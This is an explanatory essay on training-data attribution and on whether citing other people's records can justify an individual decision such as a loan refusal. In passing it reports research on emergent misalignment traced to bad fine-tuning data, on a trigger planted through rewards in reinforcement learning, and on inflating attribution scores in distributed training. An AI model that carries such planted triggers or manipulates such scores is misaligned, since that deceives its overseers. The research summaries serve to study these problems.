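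A record can also matter by making a prediction more certain. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of records by how much uncertainty about the prediction would increase without it. In the version the paper calculates, the score doesn't depend on the labels, so all ten of Mira's borrowers would get the same score, since they differ only in whether they repaid. This wouldn't show which borrowers pulled Mira's own score down, but it might help her argue that ten borrowers are too few.

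Researchers often use similarity as a substitute for influence in language models because it takes less computation. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested how well the two agree by comparing 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity, or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task. The study did not retrain the models without the highly ranked records, so it does not show which of the methods is right.

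Similarity methods can still outperform other methods in some tests. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, so they knew which documents supplied each fact. They checked how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90 per cent of them. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent, and EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. A standard keyword search did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive names.

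Part of the failure came from the error measure. When a model predicts a word with probability $p$, the usual measure multiplies the word's gradient by $1-p$. A word predicted with 99 per cent confidence therefore hardly counts, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its most relevant words. With these changes, a simple gradient method found 100 per cent of the correct documents in one setting, up from 1 per cent.

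The benchmark tests whether a method finds the documents that teach a fact, which is not quite the same as finding influential ones. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one may change almost nothing, so a low leave-one-out score for that document would be correct. A credit dataset with many similar defaulters would raise the same problem.

### What the best methods could do by late 2026

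Researchers commonly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test a method against retraining. They delete a random part of the training data, retrain the model, and record how an output changes. They repeat this with many random deletions, then check whether the method ranks the changes in the right order. A score of 1 means the order is perfect, and a score near 0 means the method is no better than guessing.

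Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scored much higher than earlier methods. With 1 per cent of the training data deleted, it scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, while the earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma test covered only the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. MAGIC's scores fell as more data was deleted, because it adds up the separate effects of the records.

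MAGIC suits a lender that has to explain one refusal. For a single prediction by ResNet-9, it took about 15 minutes on one processor, while the older methods TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC has to repeat the work for every prediction, so Nubank could not use it for all its customers. The older methods need little extra computation for each additional prediction.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce that computation by passing combinations of many predictions backwards through training. They then estimate the separate influences from a limited number of such passes. Their method, SPELL, predicts the effects of deleting training data. The table gives its scores for 500 predictions when they deleted 1 per cent of the data.

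| Model | Parameters | MAGIC, 500 passes | SPELL, 100 passes | SPELL, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | 10 million | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Language model fine-tuned on short stories | 92 million | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

SPELL did better than the other low-compute methods in the comparison, but using a fifth of the passes roughly halved its score. A lender that has to answer many applicants would still have to choose between heavy computation and much weaker estimates. Faster software helps a little. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for attribution in large language models, is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest existing libraries.

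A high LDS also does not guarantee that a method predicts a decision correctly. For Mira, the influence function estimates that deleting any one defaulter adds 0.05 and deleting any one repayer subtracts 0.05. These estimates rank all the single-example deletions correctly, so the method would score a perfect 1 on this test. Yet it predicts that the lender would refuse her if one defaulter were deleted, when the lender would approve her.

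MAGIC may also not work on models that lenders already use. It requires that small changes in the weights of the records have regular effects on the finished model, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines lack this property. They could often restore it by changing the routine, or by treating the first few hundred steps as fixed and attributing only what came later. A lender that trained its model without planning for attribution might therefore have to train a new one, and an explanation of the new model would not explain Mira's refusal.

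In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) aims to remove the error that remains when a method only adds up the effects of records. Gunn's method also uses second and higher derivatives, like the $0.005w^2$ that would have corrected Mira's estimate. Gunn proves that the method can predict a model's output after the deletion of a few records to any desired accuracy, provided that the higher terms shrink quickly enough. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much computing time and storage. Gunn tested the assumption about shrinking terms only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model called microgpt, so the result is promising but not yet much of a practical tool for lenders.

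### Tracing a part of the network to its training data

All the methods described so far attribute an output to training records. Researchers can also attribute the behavior of one part of the network to training records by replacing the output $f$ in the influence formula with a measure of that behavior.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ranked training samples by their influence on individual induction heads, which are components of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mira Novak", an induction head makes "Novak" more likely the next time "Mira" appears. To compute the influence on one head, they restricted the gradients and the Hessian to that head's parameters. Many of the highest-ranked samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

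They then checked the ranking by retraining four models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Saphra's experiments on grammatical structure also changed how a model trained, but did not trace the structure to particular records.

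Even so, the heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without the influential samples. Those samples mostly affected how soon the heads appeared, and the heads seem to depend on patterns spread throughout the data. The researchers also applied the method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but nobody has tested those rankings by retraining the models, because it would have cost too much.

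Kowal and colleagues measure how much training examples influence a direction inside the network, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some trait. They worked with two language models, of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning such models on narrowly bad material, such as bad medical advice, can make them behave badly on unrelated subjects. The team mixed bad and harmless examples in equal numbers, ranked them by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the top-ranked ones and trained again. Another language model then rated the result. On the 7-billion-parameter model, removing those examples lowered the rating for all four datasets, and the new method did better than ordinary influence functions.

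Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes with either method. A shortcut that measures only how strongly each example activates the direction took 57 seconds and often worked about as well as ordinary influence functions. The shortcut is more like a similarity score than an estimate of influence, so the evidence for it comes from the retraining, not the formula.

Neither study tested a credit model, but a lender could use this kind of method to connect a mechanism-level explanation with a design-level one. Suppose a bank finds that a feature inside its network, which responds to irregular income, lowered an applicant's score. It could then look for the past customers whose records contributed most to that feature. The bank would have to be careful about what it told the applicant, because some of those customers may have had irregular incomes and repaid in full. Their records could have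 taught the network to detect irregular income without teaching it to treat irregular income as a risk, and retraining without them might leave the applicant's score unchanged or even lower it.

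## How far an attribution can be trusted for a single decision

Suppose the lender tells Mira that she was refused because of the record of one past borrower, a defaulter named Jonas. With her ten records and a cut-off of 0.55, this is correct, because retraining without Jonas raises her score to 5/9 and gets her the loan. A bank with a network like Nubank's would find the same claim much harder to justify. It would have estimated Jonas's influence instead of retraining, so the estimate has to match what retraining would show. The effect also has to hold when the random seed changes, and removing Jonas's record alone has to be enough to change the decision. Someone outside the bank also has to be able to check the claim, unless Mira takes the bank's word for it.

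### The dispute over influence functions

The neural network on which Koh and Liang got a good result had only about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, retrained the network without each one in turn, and compared the estimated effect of removing it with the actual effect. The table gives the correlations for networks that recognise handwritten digits, where 1 would be a perfect match.

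| Network | Test image with the largest error | Test image with a middling error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LeNet, 44,000 parameters | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Accuracy also depended on how the network was trained and varied from case to case. In a network small enough for its Hessian to be calculated exactly, the correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 when it didn't. In the small digit network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Checking the method on a few applicants therefore doesn't show a lender that it is accurate for Mira.

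On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photos, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer on all the photos, the error on one test photo fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of leaving out one photo.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that most of the mismatch isn't error at all. Some of it does come from the calculation, which uses a straight-line approximation and only approximates the Hessian. But for most networks these errors were at least ten times smaller than the mismatch from three other sources:

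- Retraining usually starts from new random parameters, while the formula describes small moves away from the finished ones.
- Developers add a damping term to make the calculation possible, and this term holds the parameters close to where they already are.
- Developers often stop training before the error reaches its minimum, so a comparison with retraining can include the effect of extra training.

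Mira's table shows how extra training can hide the effect of removing someone from the data. Suppose the lender stopped the run after two steps, when her score was 0.60, then removed Jonas, who had defaulted, and continued training until the score settled at 0.556. Removing Jonas would have helped Mira, because the same extra training with him still in the data would have lowered her score to 0.50. But comparing 0.556 with the earlier 0.60 would make the removal seem to have hurt her.

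Bae and colleagues show that influence functions closely track a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the model would change if training discounted a record while keeping the model's predictions close to its current ones. That is a good defence of using influence functions to find mislabelled records. It helps Mira less, because "Jonas's record led to your refusal" is most naturally read as a claim about a training run that never included his record, while the response function describes an adjustment to a model that has already learned from it. After this reply, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because they thought the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

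Since then MAGIC has come close to matching retraining, but methods that need less compute still give uneven results. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on language models. The researchers trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as those like "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model preferred correct test sentences to incorrect ones, the removed sentences had taught the property, and a good method should rank them highly. On average the highly ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. The paper also cites earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

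A past borrower could similarly rank highly for Mira because they used the same bank or applied in the same month. The record might be influential, but if the lender mentions that this borrower also had her type of job, she will probably think, wrongly, that the job is why.

### The same data with another seed

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, which is a problem even for an attribution method that predicts retraining perfectly. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers with and without each record, from ten random starting points. They tested whether a record's effect could be distinguished from the ordinary differences between runs.

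The attributions were usually not statistically significant. The average p-value was 0.33 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 for a set of 500 photos, while the conventional threshold is 0.05. Fixing the starting point and varying only how the program grouped the records into batches lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.49. For a more complex type of network, the average on the digits was 0.79 even with a fixed starting point.

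Some records did affect some predictions consistently, but this was rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only in those cases. A lender could test whether Jonas's record consistently affects Mira's prediction by retraining the model with and without it, using ten seeds each. A consistent attribution score can't replace this test, because one method in the study gave consistent scores for the digits even though the effects measured by retraining were inconsistent. The researchers took this as a sign that the method was overconfident.

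A method's average test score can also look dependable when its individual results are not. *dattri* (2024), a library of attribution methods, reports that LDS results generally vary little across models trained with five different seeds. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of removing many records together, so this stability doesn't extend to the estimated effect of one borrower's record on one applicant's decision.

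Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose making the randomness part of the answer. They treat a training run as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models, and a record as influential if removing it changes that distribution. Suppose that, across all seeds, a network's scores for Mira follow a bell curve around 0.54, and that Ines is another past borrower:

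| Training data | Average score | Standard deviation | Runs that score her above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 0.540 | 0.02 | 31% |
| Without Jonas | 0.545 | 0.02 | 40% |
| Without Ines | 0.540 | 0.04 | 40% |

Removing either borrower improves Mira's chances equally, but a method based only on the average would miss Ines. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a simple regression, where removing one record barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs. They also identified handwritten digits with this kind of effect and confirmed it by retraining.

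Their work also bears on the fragility dispute. They prove, under certain assumptions, that unrolling approaches the influence function as training runs get longer, even for networks whose error has many minima. This better justifies using influence functions to describe many possible runs, but not the particular run that produced the lender's model.

On this approach, the lender would tell Mira that Jonas's record raised her risk of refusal from 60 to 69 per cent. She could object that her refusal came from one model, not a distribution of models. To work out the record's effect on that model, the lender would need the original seed and batches. It would also have to decide what "the same run without Jonas" means, since deleting a record can change which other records are batched together. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the record in place and giving it zero weight.

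The spread between runs also means the lender could have chosen among several equally accurate models that disagree about Mira. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 90 per cent of people can disagree about up to 20 per cent of them, if they are wrong about different people. The job table and the district table had the same training error, yet one would refuse Mira and the other would approve her.

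In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) compared face-matching models whose training data differed by a single image. The models disagreed on 12 per cent of predictions, although their accuracy differed by less than 2 per cent.

### When one stranger's record changes the result

Black and Fredrikson's title refers to a person's outcome depending on whether some other individual happened to be in the training data. They measure it by the largest change in the chance of any decision that removing one record can cause. If $d_D(x)$ is the decision about applicant $x$ by a model trained on data $D$, this is

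$$\max_{z,k}\left|P(d_D(x)=k)-P(d_{D\setminus z}(x)=k)\right|,$$

where $z$ ranges over the records and $k$ over the possible decisions, and the probabilities cover the random elements of training. Mira's table involves no chance once the run has settled, so with a cut-off of 0.55 she scores 1, the highest possible value. In the bell-curve example she scores at least 0.09, because of Jonas.

To see how common this is, Black and Fredrikson removed 100 randomly chosen records (50 for the face dataset) from each dataset, one at a time. They retrained with the same seed after each removal and counted the people whose prediction changed at least once.

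| Dataset | What the model predicts | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | whether someone is creditworthy | about 7% |
| Adult, from the US census | whether someone earns over $50,000 | about 10% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | whether two photos show the same person | about 77% |

For these models, the first two figures are minimums, since testing more removals could only raise them. The figure for faces is less certain because the program formed new pairs of photos during training, which added some randomness, although a smaller test with fixed pairs gave similar results. More data didn't reliably help. The rate for a set of 60,000 clothing photos was within one percentage point of the rate for German Credit, which had only 800 training records.

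In one case, the census model predicted with 87 per cent confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned over $50,000. A new model trained without the record of a 39-year-old man who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry made the opposite prediction. Removing his record changed 603 predictions in all. Nothing obvious connects him to the woman, so a lender looking for similar past cases would not have found him.

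These results seem to conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that few single records have a dependable effect. Both findings can hold if many of the changes are due to chance in a particular training run. With the seed fixed, leaving out one record slightly alters the later steps of training, which moves some people across the cut-off. With another seed, leaving out the same record might affect different people. Black and Fredrikson found that the problem persisted across seeds, but this doesn't show that the same record changes the same person's result each time. If it doesn't, "Jonas's record led to your refusal" could be true of the run that took place, yet Mira might learn nothing from it about what Jonas has to do with her.

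A lender can reduce this sensitivity. One option is a simple linear model, which Black and Fredrikson describe as more stable. It was almost as accurate as the deep network on the credit data (74.5 against 75.0 per cent) and the census data (84.0 against 84.2). Another option is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, set the limit, and Black and Fredrikson prove that their measure can't exceed $e^{\epsilon}-1+\delta$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no single borrower's record could change Mira's chance of refusal by more than about 11 percentage points. A stronger guarantee also means that a lender can explain less of the decision by citing a single record.

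### Any two of the five

Now suppose the lender's cut-off is 0.60. Removing Jonas still raises Mira's score to 0.556, but the lender still refuses her. The same happens if any one of the other four defaulters is removed instead. By the leave-one-out test, no single record changed the decision. But removing any two defaulters raises her score to 5/8, or 0.625, and she gets the loan. The five defaulters form ten pairs, and each defaulter belongs to four of them, so the lender has no reason to single out Jonas, or any one pair, as responsible for the refusal.

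Adding up individual effects doesn't fix this. The influence function gives each defaulter an effect of 0.05, so it puts Mira's score without two of them at exactly 0.60 and predicts a refusal. Retraining gives 0.625. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn more generally that summed scores do not equal a group's effect, and that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different questions. Mira's score shows how much the difference can matter:

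| What the lender changes | Her score | Cut-off 0.55 | Cut-off 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one defaulter at half weight | 0.526 | refusal | refusal |
| Removes one defaulter | 0.556 | loan | refusal |
| Corrects one defaulter's label to "repaid" | 0.600 | loan | refusal |
| Removes two defaulters | 0.625 | loan | loan |

If Mira suspects that the lender wrongly recorded Jonas as a defaulter, she needs the row about correcting a label. A leave-one-out score doesn't provide that information because it measures the effect of removing his record entirely.

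Large groups of records can also have less effect than their scores suggest. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a language model less toxic by removing the training documents that most influenced its toxic output. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at language overall. Scoring individual words and word fragments worked much better, because most of each document was harmless.

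Some methods search for a set of records whose removal would change an output. The brittleness test, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) use in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, counts how many of the most influential records a developer has to remove before a prediction flips. With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender's prediction would flip after two removals, first Jonas's record and then another defaulter's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jinghan Yang, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace on how many and which training points would have to be removed to flip a prediction. They treat the answer as a measure of how robust the prediction is, and suggest that a person could contest a decision if the records behind it are of poor quality.

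A set found by removing the top-ranked records gives only an upper limit on how many records must be removed to change the decision, because a smaller set might also change it. Mira's lender can rule out a smaller set by retraining without each of the ten borrowers, one at a time. For Nubank's 203 million rows, checking every pair would take about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> training runs.

The smallest set can also be too large to be useful. If 500 of the lender's 1,000 past borrowers with Mira's type of job had defaulted, the lender would have to remove 167 of those defaulters to raise her score above 0.60, and any 167 would do. Naming them would tell her little more than that half of the past borrowers with her type of job defaulted, which describes the data as a whole.

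### When the model helps to make its own data

All these tests remove some records and leave the others unchanged, which isn't realistic when the lender's own decisions determine who can become a past borrower. Without Jonas's record, the original lender would have scored Mira's type of job at 0.556 and started approving people who do it. Suppose five such people borrowed before Mira applied. If four of them repaid, her score under the next model would be 9/14, or 0.64. If only one did, it would be 6/14, or 0.43, and she would still be refused. Whether Jonas's record led to her refusal would then depend on the outcomes of loans that the lender never made.

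Reinforcement learning has this problem throughout, because the model generates responses and then trains on them according to their rewards. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Some early responses from a small language model earned a bonus if they contained a nonsense code, and the model learned to produce the code when it saw a certain nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses weakened the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect.

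The attribution methods found the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best method on two of three seeds. Within the early period when learning took place, no method did clearly better than chance, so the methods had identified when the model was learning but not which responses had taught it the code.

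Nautiyal then scored individual responses, and the results changed from seed to seed. In one case, a new batch of responses from the same model reversed the conclusion. Analyzing only the code gave a more consistent signal. The study covers one small model and one artificial habit, so it provides little evidence about how often attribution fails in reinforcement learning, but it shows why a lender should compare its method with a control that uses no information about the applicant.

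### Who could check the lender's claim

Mira can't run any of these tests because she doesn't have the other borrowers' records, the training code or the computing power. Zhang and colleagues examined what outsiders can do without the model, and they mention financial risk engines as systems that outsiders often can't access at all. They train a stand-in model on the same data, calculate TRAK scores from it, and compare the scores with the results of retraining the real model on 50 subsets of the data.

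For ResNet-9, a stand-in with the same design had an LDS of 0.32. A network of similar design with only 1.5 per cent of the parameters scored 0.21, and networks with less similar designs scored 0.05 to 0.14. One of these, ResNet-18, scored 0.10, while a deeper version of ResNet-9 with about as many parameters as ResNet-18 scored 0.28. Training a stand-in to copy the real model's outputs made little difference. An applicant who could query a lender's model without limit would therefore still struggle to work out which records mattered.

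These results assume that the outsider has all the training data. For GPT-2, an older language model, scores from a copy that had not yet trained on the data in question did slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model, at 0.18 against 0.16. Using the earlier copy saves computation, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but its performance is also a reason to be careful with the scores. If a method does just as well before the model has learned from the records, its scores may reflect general features of the data more than what this model learned.

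Someone may also have distorted a reported attribution score. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied joint training, in which several organisations build one model without pooling their records. A server estimates how much each has contributed, perhaps to decide payments. They found that one participant could greatly inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy, and that this lowered the shares of most honest participants. If several banks trained a credit model this way, an auditor who checked only its accuracy would not notice the manipulation. However, the attack targets contributions to the whole model, and Gao and colleagues did not test explanations of single decisions.

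Attribution scores for a single decision can also shift when the input changes slightly, even if nobody has tampered with the training. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that influence scores become more sensitive to such changes as the number of input features grows. Two applicants with nearly identical forms could therefore receive different lists of influential borrowers.

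A lender can more easily influence the answer by trying several attribution methods and seeds, then reporting the list of borrowers that makes its data look best. Choosing the method and seeds before anyone applies would prevent this. An independent auditor with access to the data and code could then retrain the model with several seeds, leaving out the cited records, and see how often Mira gets her loan.

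## Explaining a decision by other people's cases

Suppose the auditor confirms the lender's claim that it would have given Mira her loan if Jonas's record had not been in the training data. Mira has never met Jonas, and she could accept every number in the audit and still ask what his default has to do with her.

The explanation "because of Jonas" bears a mostly superficial resemblance to a court's reasoning when it settles one person's case by citing another's, though the resemblance can make it sound like a familiar kind of reason.

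### Why Jonas is not a precedent

In 1932 the House of Lords ruled on a claim by May Donoghue, who said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. It held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if its product reaches them with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. Soon afterwards an Australian doctor, Richard Grant, sued after chemicals left in woollen underwear gave him dermatitis. The makers argued that his case was different because the ginger beer came in a sealed bottle, whereas a shop could have opened the packets of underwear. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, found for Grant in 1935. It reasoned that both products had reached the user with the defect they had when they left the factory, so the seal had not been essential to the earlier ruling.

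Although the products were different, Donoghue's case about ginger beer counted in the later case about underwear because the two cases shared a ground. The underwear's makers could challenge that ground by pointing to a difference between the cases, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent.

Influence provides no such ground, because a record can be influential without being similar. In Black and Fredrikson's census example, the self-employed woman could point out that the man whose record reversed her prediction differs from her in age, schooling and work, but this would not change his record's influence.

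A precedent can also remain valid when its facts are in doubt. Nobody proved that there was a snail, because the Lords ruled only on whether the facts Donoghue alleged would support a claim, and the parties then settled. By contrast, if a clerk wrongly recorded Jonas as a defaulter, his record still lowers Mira's score but is not evidence about who repays. Such errors may appear often in explanations. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) observe in *AIDE* that mislabelled and ambiguous records tend to appear as explanations for any prediction, because they strongly affect where the model draws the line between classes.

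Some influential records count against the outcome. Borrowers with Mira's type of job who repaid their loans raised her score about as much as the defaulters lowered it. A lender that listed the most influential borrowers without regard to whether they raised or lowered her score could explain her refusal by naming people who repaid. A court has to say why it is not following contrary cases, whereas the lender's training program averages them in with the rest.

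Finally, a loan default is an event rather than a decision, so it doesn't come with a judge's reasons as a precedent does. Amsterdam's training data was a little closer to case law, because officials had decided whether each past applicant was worth investigating. But a model trained on those labels learns from the officials' decisions without their reasoning.

### When a past borrower could supply a reason

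Now suppose that Jonas had the same type of job as Mira, that the lender recorded his default correctly, and that he defaulted because his work stopped for the winter. Mira's work stops in winter too. His case is now somewhat relevant to hers, and she can argue that hers is different, perhaps by showing that she has three months' savings.

The winter gap makes this a reason. It would be just as good a reason if Jonas had borrowed from another lender and had never been in the training data. His influence on her score adds separate evidence that the lender did not pick a story afterwards to justify a score that came from elsewhere. That evidence is limited, because the lender's table has no column for winter work, and training would have produced the same 0.50 if Jonas had gambled the money away.

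The lender would also have to mention the other nine borrowers with Mira's type of job, of whom four defaulted and five repaid. Mira resembles all ten equally in the only respect the lender recorded, so the lender's reason is that half of them defaulted, and Jonas is an illustration of it. A record that is both influential and relevantly similar can therefore make a reason easier to understand and to dispute, but it will seldom be the whole reason. An exception is a prediction that rests on a single record, as in Bacha and George's example. In that case the lender could truthfully cite one person, and the applicant would have a strong complaint that one person is not enough.

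### Judging one person by what others did

Many people would object even if Jonas were a well-chosen case. One participant interviewed for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) said that a lender should look at whether the applicant can repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan".

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a careful version of this worry in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She imagined a taxi that weaves across the road at night and forces a driver, Mrs Smith, into a parked car. Mrs Smith knows only that six of the ten taxis out that night belonged to Red Cab and four to Green Cab. The taxi was therefore probably Red Cab's, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not. Yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay because of these numbers alone. Thomson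 argued that they lack the right causal connection to the accident. A witness reports a red taxi because the taxi was red, but Red Cab would have had six of the ten taxis on the road whichever company's driver was at fault.

Jonas's default has no causal connection of this kind to Mira's future payments. Her type of job may have one, if winter layoffs would cut her income. But Thomson was writing about liability, and a lender that refuses Mira a loan is not holding her responsible for anything. Thomson's argument is stronger for the people Rotterdam investigated for fraud, whom the city suspected partly because of what it had found in other people's files.

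The usual reply is that all prediction generalises from others. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We trust even the witness's word only because of what we know about other witnesses' eyesight and honesty. Nobody yet knows whether Mira will repay this loan, so the lender has to rely on some generalisation. Looking at her savings instead would help her because past borrowers with savings usually repaid. This reply defeats any general ban on learning from other people, but it leaves open which generalisations are acceptable.

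In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals is compatible with using statistics about them. He holds that it requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Judgements about their choices must also not belittle their capacity to choose for themselves.

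By Eidelson's standard, Mira has a good complaint if she offered the lender ten years of rent receipts and it considered only her type of job. Her complaint is that the lender ignored the receipts, which it could correct while still learning from past borrowers. Nubank's network learned almost entirely from other people's records, but it probably comes closer to the standard than the table does because it uses the customer's own transactions.

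### England's exam grades in 2020

England tried judging individuals partly by other people's results in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools and the government had cancelled exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for two things: the grade they thought each student would have got, and a ranking of the students in each subject. It then worked out how many of each grade a school should receive. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, the formula came to

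$$P=C+r\,(q-p).$$

Here $P$ is the share of the school's students who would get a given grade in a subject, and $C$ is the share who got it there in recent years, usually the previous three. The term $q$ is the share predicted for this year's class from its earlier exam results, based on national patterns, $p$ is the same prediction for the past classes, and $r$ is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available. After some further adjustments, Ofqual assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

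Leila, an invented student, ranks top of 20 in physics at a school where nobody recently got an A*, the highest grade, so $C$ is zero. If this year's class did as well in earlier exams as past classes did, $q$ equals $p$ and $P$ is also zero, so she can't get an A* however good her work is. If the class is stronger, with $q$ at 5 per cent, $p$ at 2 per cent and full records, $P$ is 3 per cent, which is less than one student in 20. Her own earlier results affect her grade only as part of the class's total.

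About 39 per cent of the A-level grades that students received on 13 August were lower than their teachers had proposed. Four days later the authorities gave way and let each student keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

The formula fails Eidelson's test fairly clearly. Teachers had seen two years of each student's work, but in larger classes Ofqual used their judgement only to rank the students. In very small classes it used the teachers' grades, so two equally good students could get different grades because their classes differed in size. Thomson's test gives a similar result, since nothing Leila did could have affected the grades of the students before her.

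Ofqual had a serious reason for looking beyond the teachers' grades. After the reversal, about 38 per cent of A-level grades were A or above, compared with about 25 per cent the year before, which suggests that many teachers had been generous. Past results were a poor guide to whether Leila deserved an A*, even though they gave a reasonable estimate of how many a school would normally earn.

Mira's complaint is weaker than Leila's in one respect. A grade is supposed to certify work a student has already done, and better evidence of that work existed, while a lender is guessing about the future. But where the applicant has relevant evidence about herself and the lender ignores it, the two complaints are much the same.

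Ofqual wrote the formula by hand and published it on results day, so students did not need training-data attribution to find out exactly how their predecessors' results had affected their own. Many of them objected to this influence.

### How people judge explanations that cite similar cases

Binns and colleagues tested such explanations on volunteers in Britain, using invented people who had received unfavourable automated decisions. Sarah, for instance, does not qualify for the cheapest car insurance. One version describes Claire, a past customer of about the same age who drove similarly and had an accident the following year. Other versions show how much each fact about Sarah counted, list what would have to change for a different result, or give percentages for people in her demographic groups.

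The researchers interviewed 19 people and then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each judged 12 cases, with one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people saw the same refusals explained in all four styles. With similar-case explanations, they thought the factors were less appropriate and the process less fair than with the other styles, and in the loan cases they thought the applicant deserved the result less. The differences were most consistent in comparison with explanations of what would have to change for a different decision.

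Mira would normally get one letter from one lender, so the experiment with a single style is closer to her situation. Someone who has applied to several lenders might be able to compare their letters.

The interviews suggest why similar cases did badly. Several participants tried to distinguish the case, much as the underwear makers had. "We have no idea why John wasn't able to pay off the loan," one said of a past borrower, who might have suddenly become terminally ill. The explanation gave John's characteristics and his default but no cause, so participants couldn't tell whether his case was relevant to the applicant's.

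*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used a real model, trained on Florida records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Each of 160 American crowdworkers judged six predictions, explained in one of the same four styles. The similar-case version usually gave the number of past defendants with identical recorded features and the percentage of them who had the predicted outcome. After the researchers adjusted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race, this style seemed less fair than the two styles that described the model as a whole. The p-values were 0.06 and 0.08, just above the conventional threshold for significance, so the result is suggestive at best.

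Some participants complained that the evidence was thin. One noted that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The complaint was reasonable, because in 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. A lower fairness rating may therefore mean that an explanation has helped people see how weak the evidence is. If the lender tells Mira that five of the ten borrowers like her repaid, she will probably, and rightly, think less of its decision.

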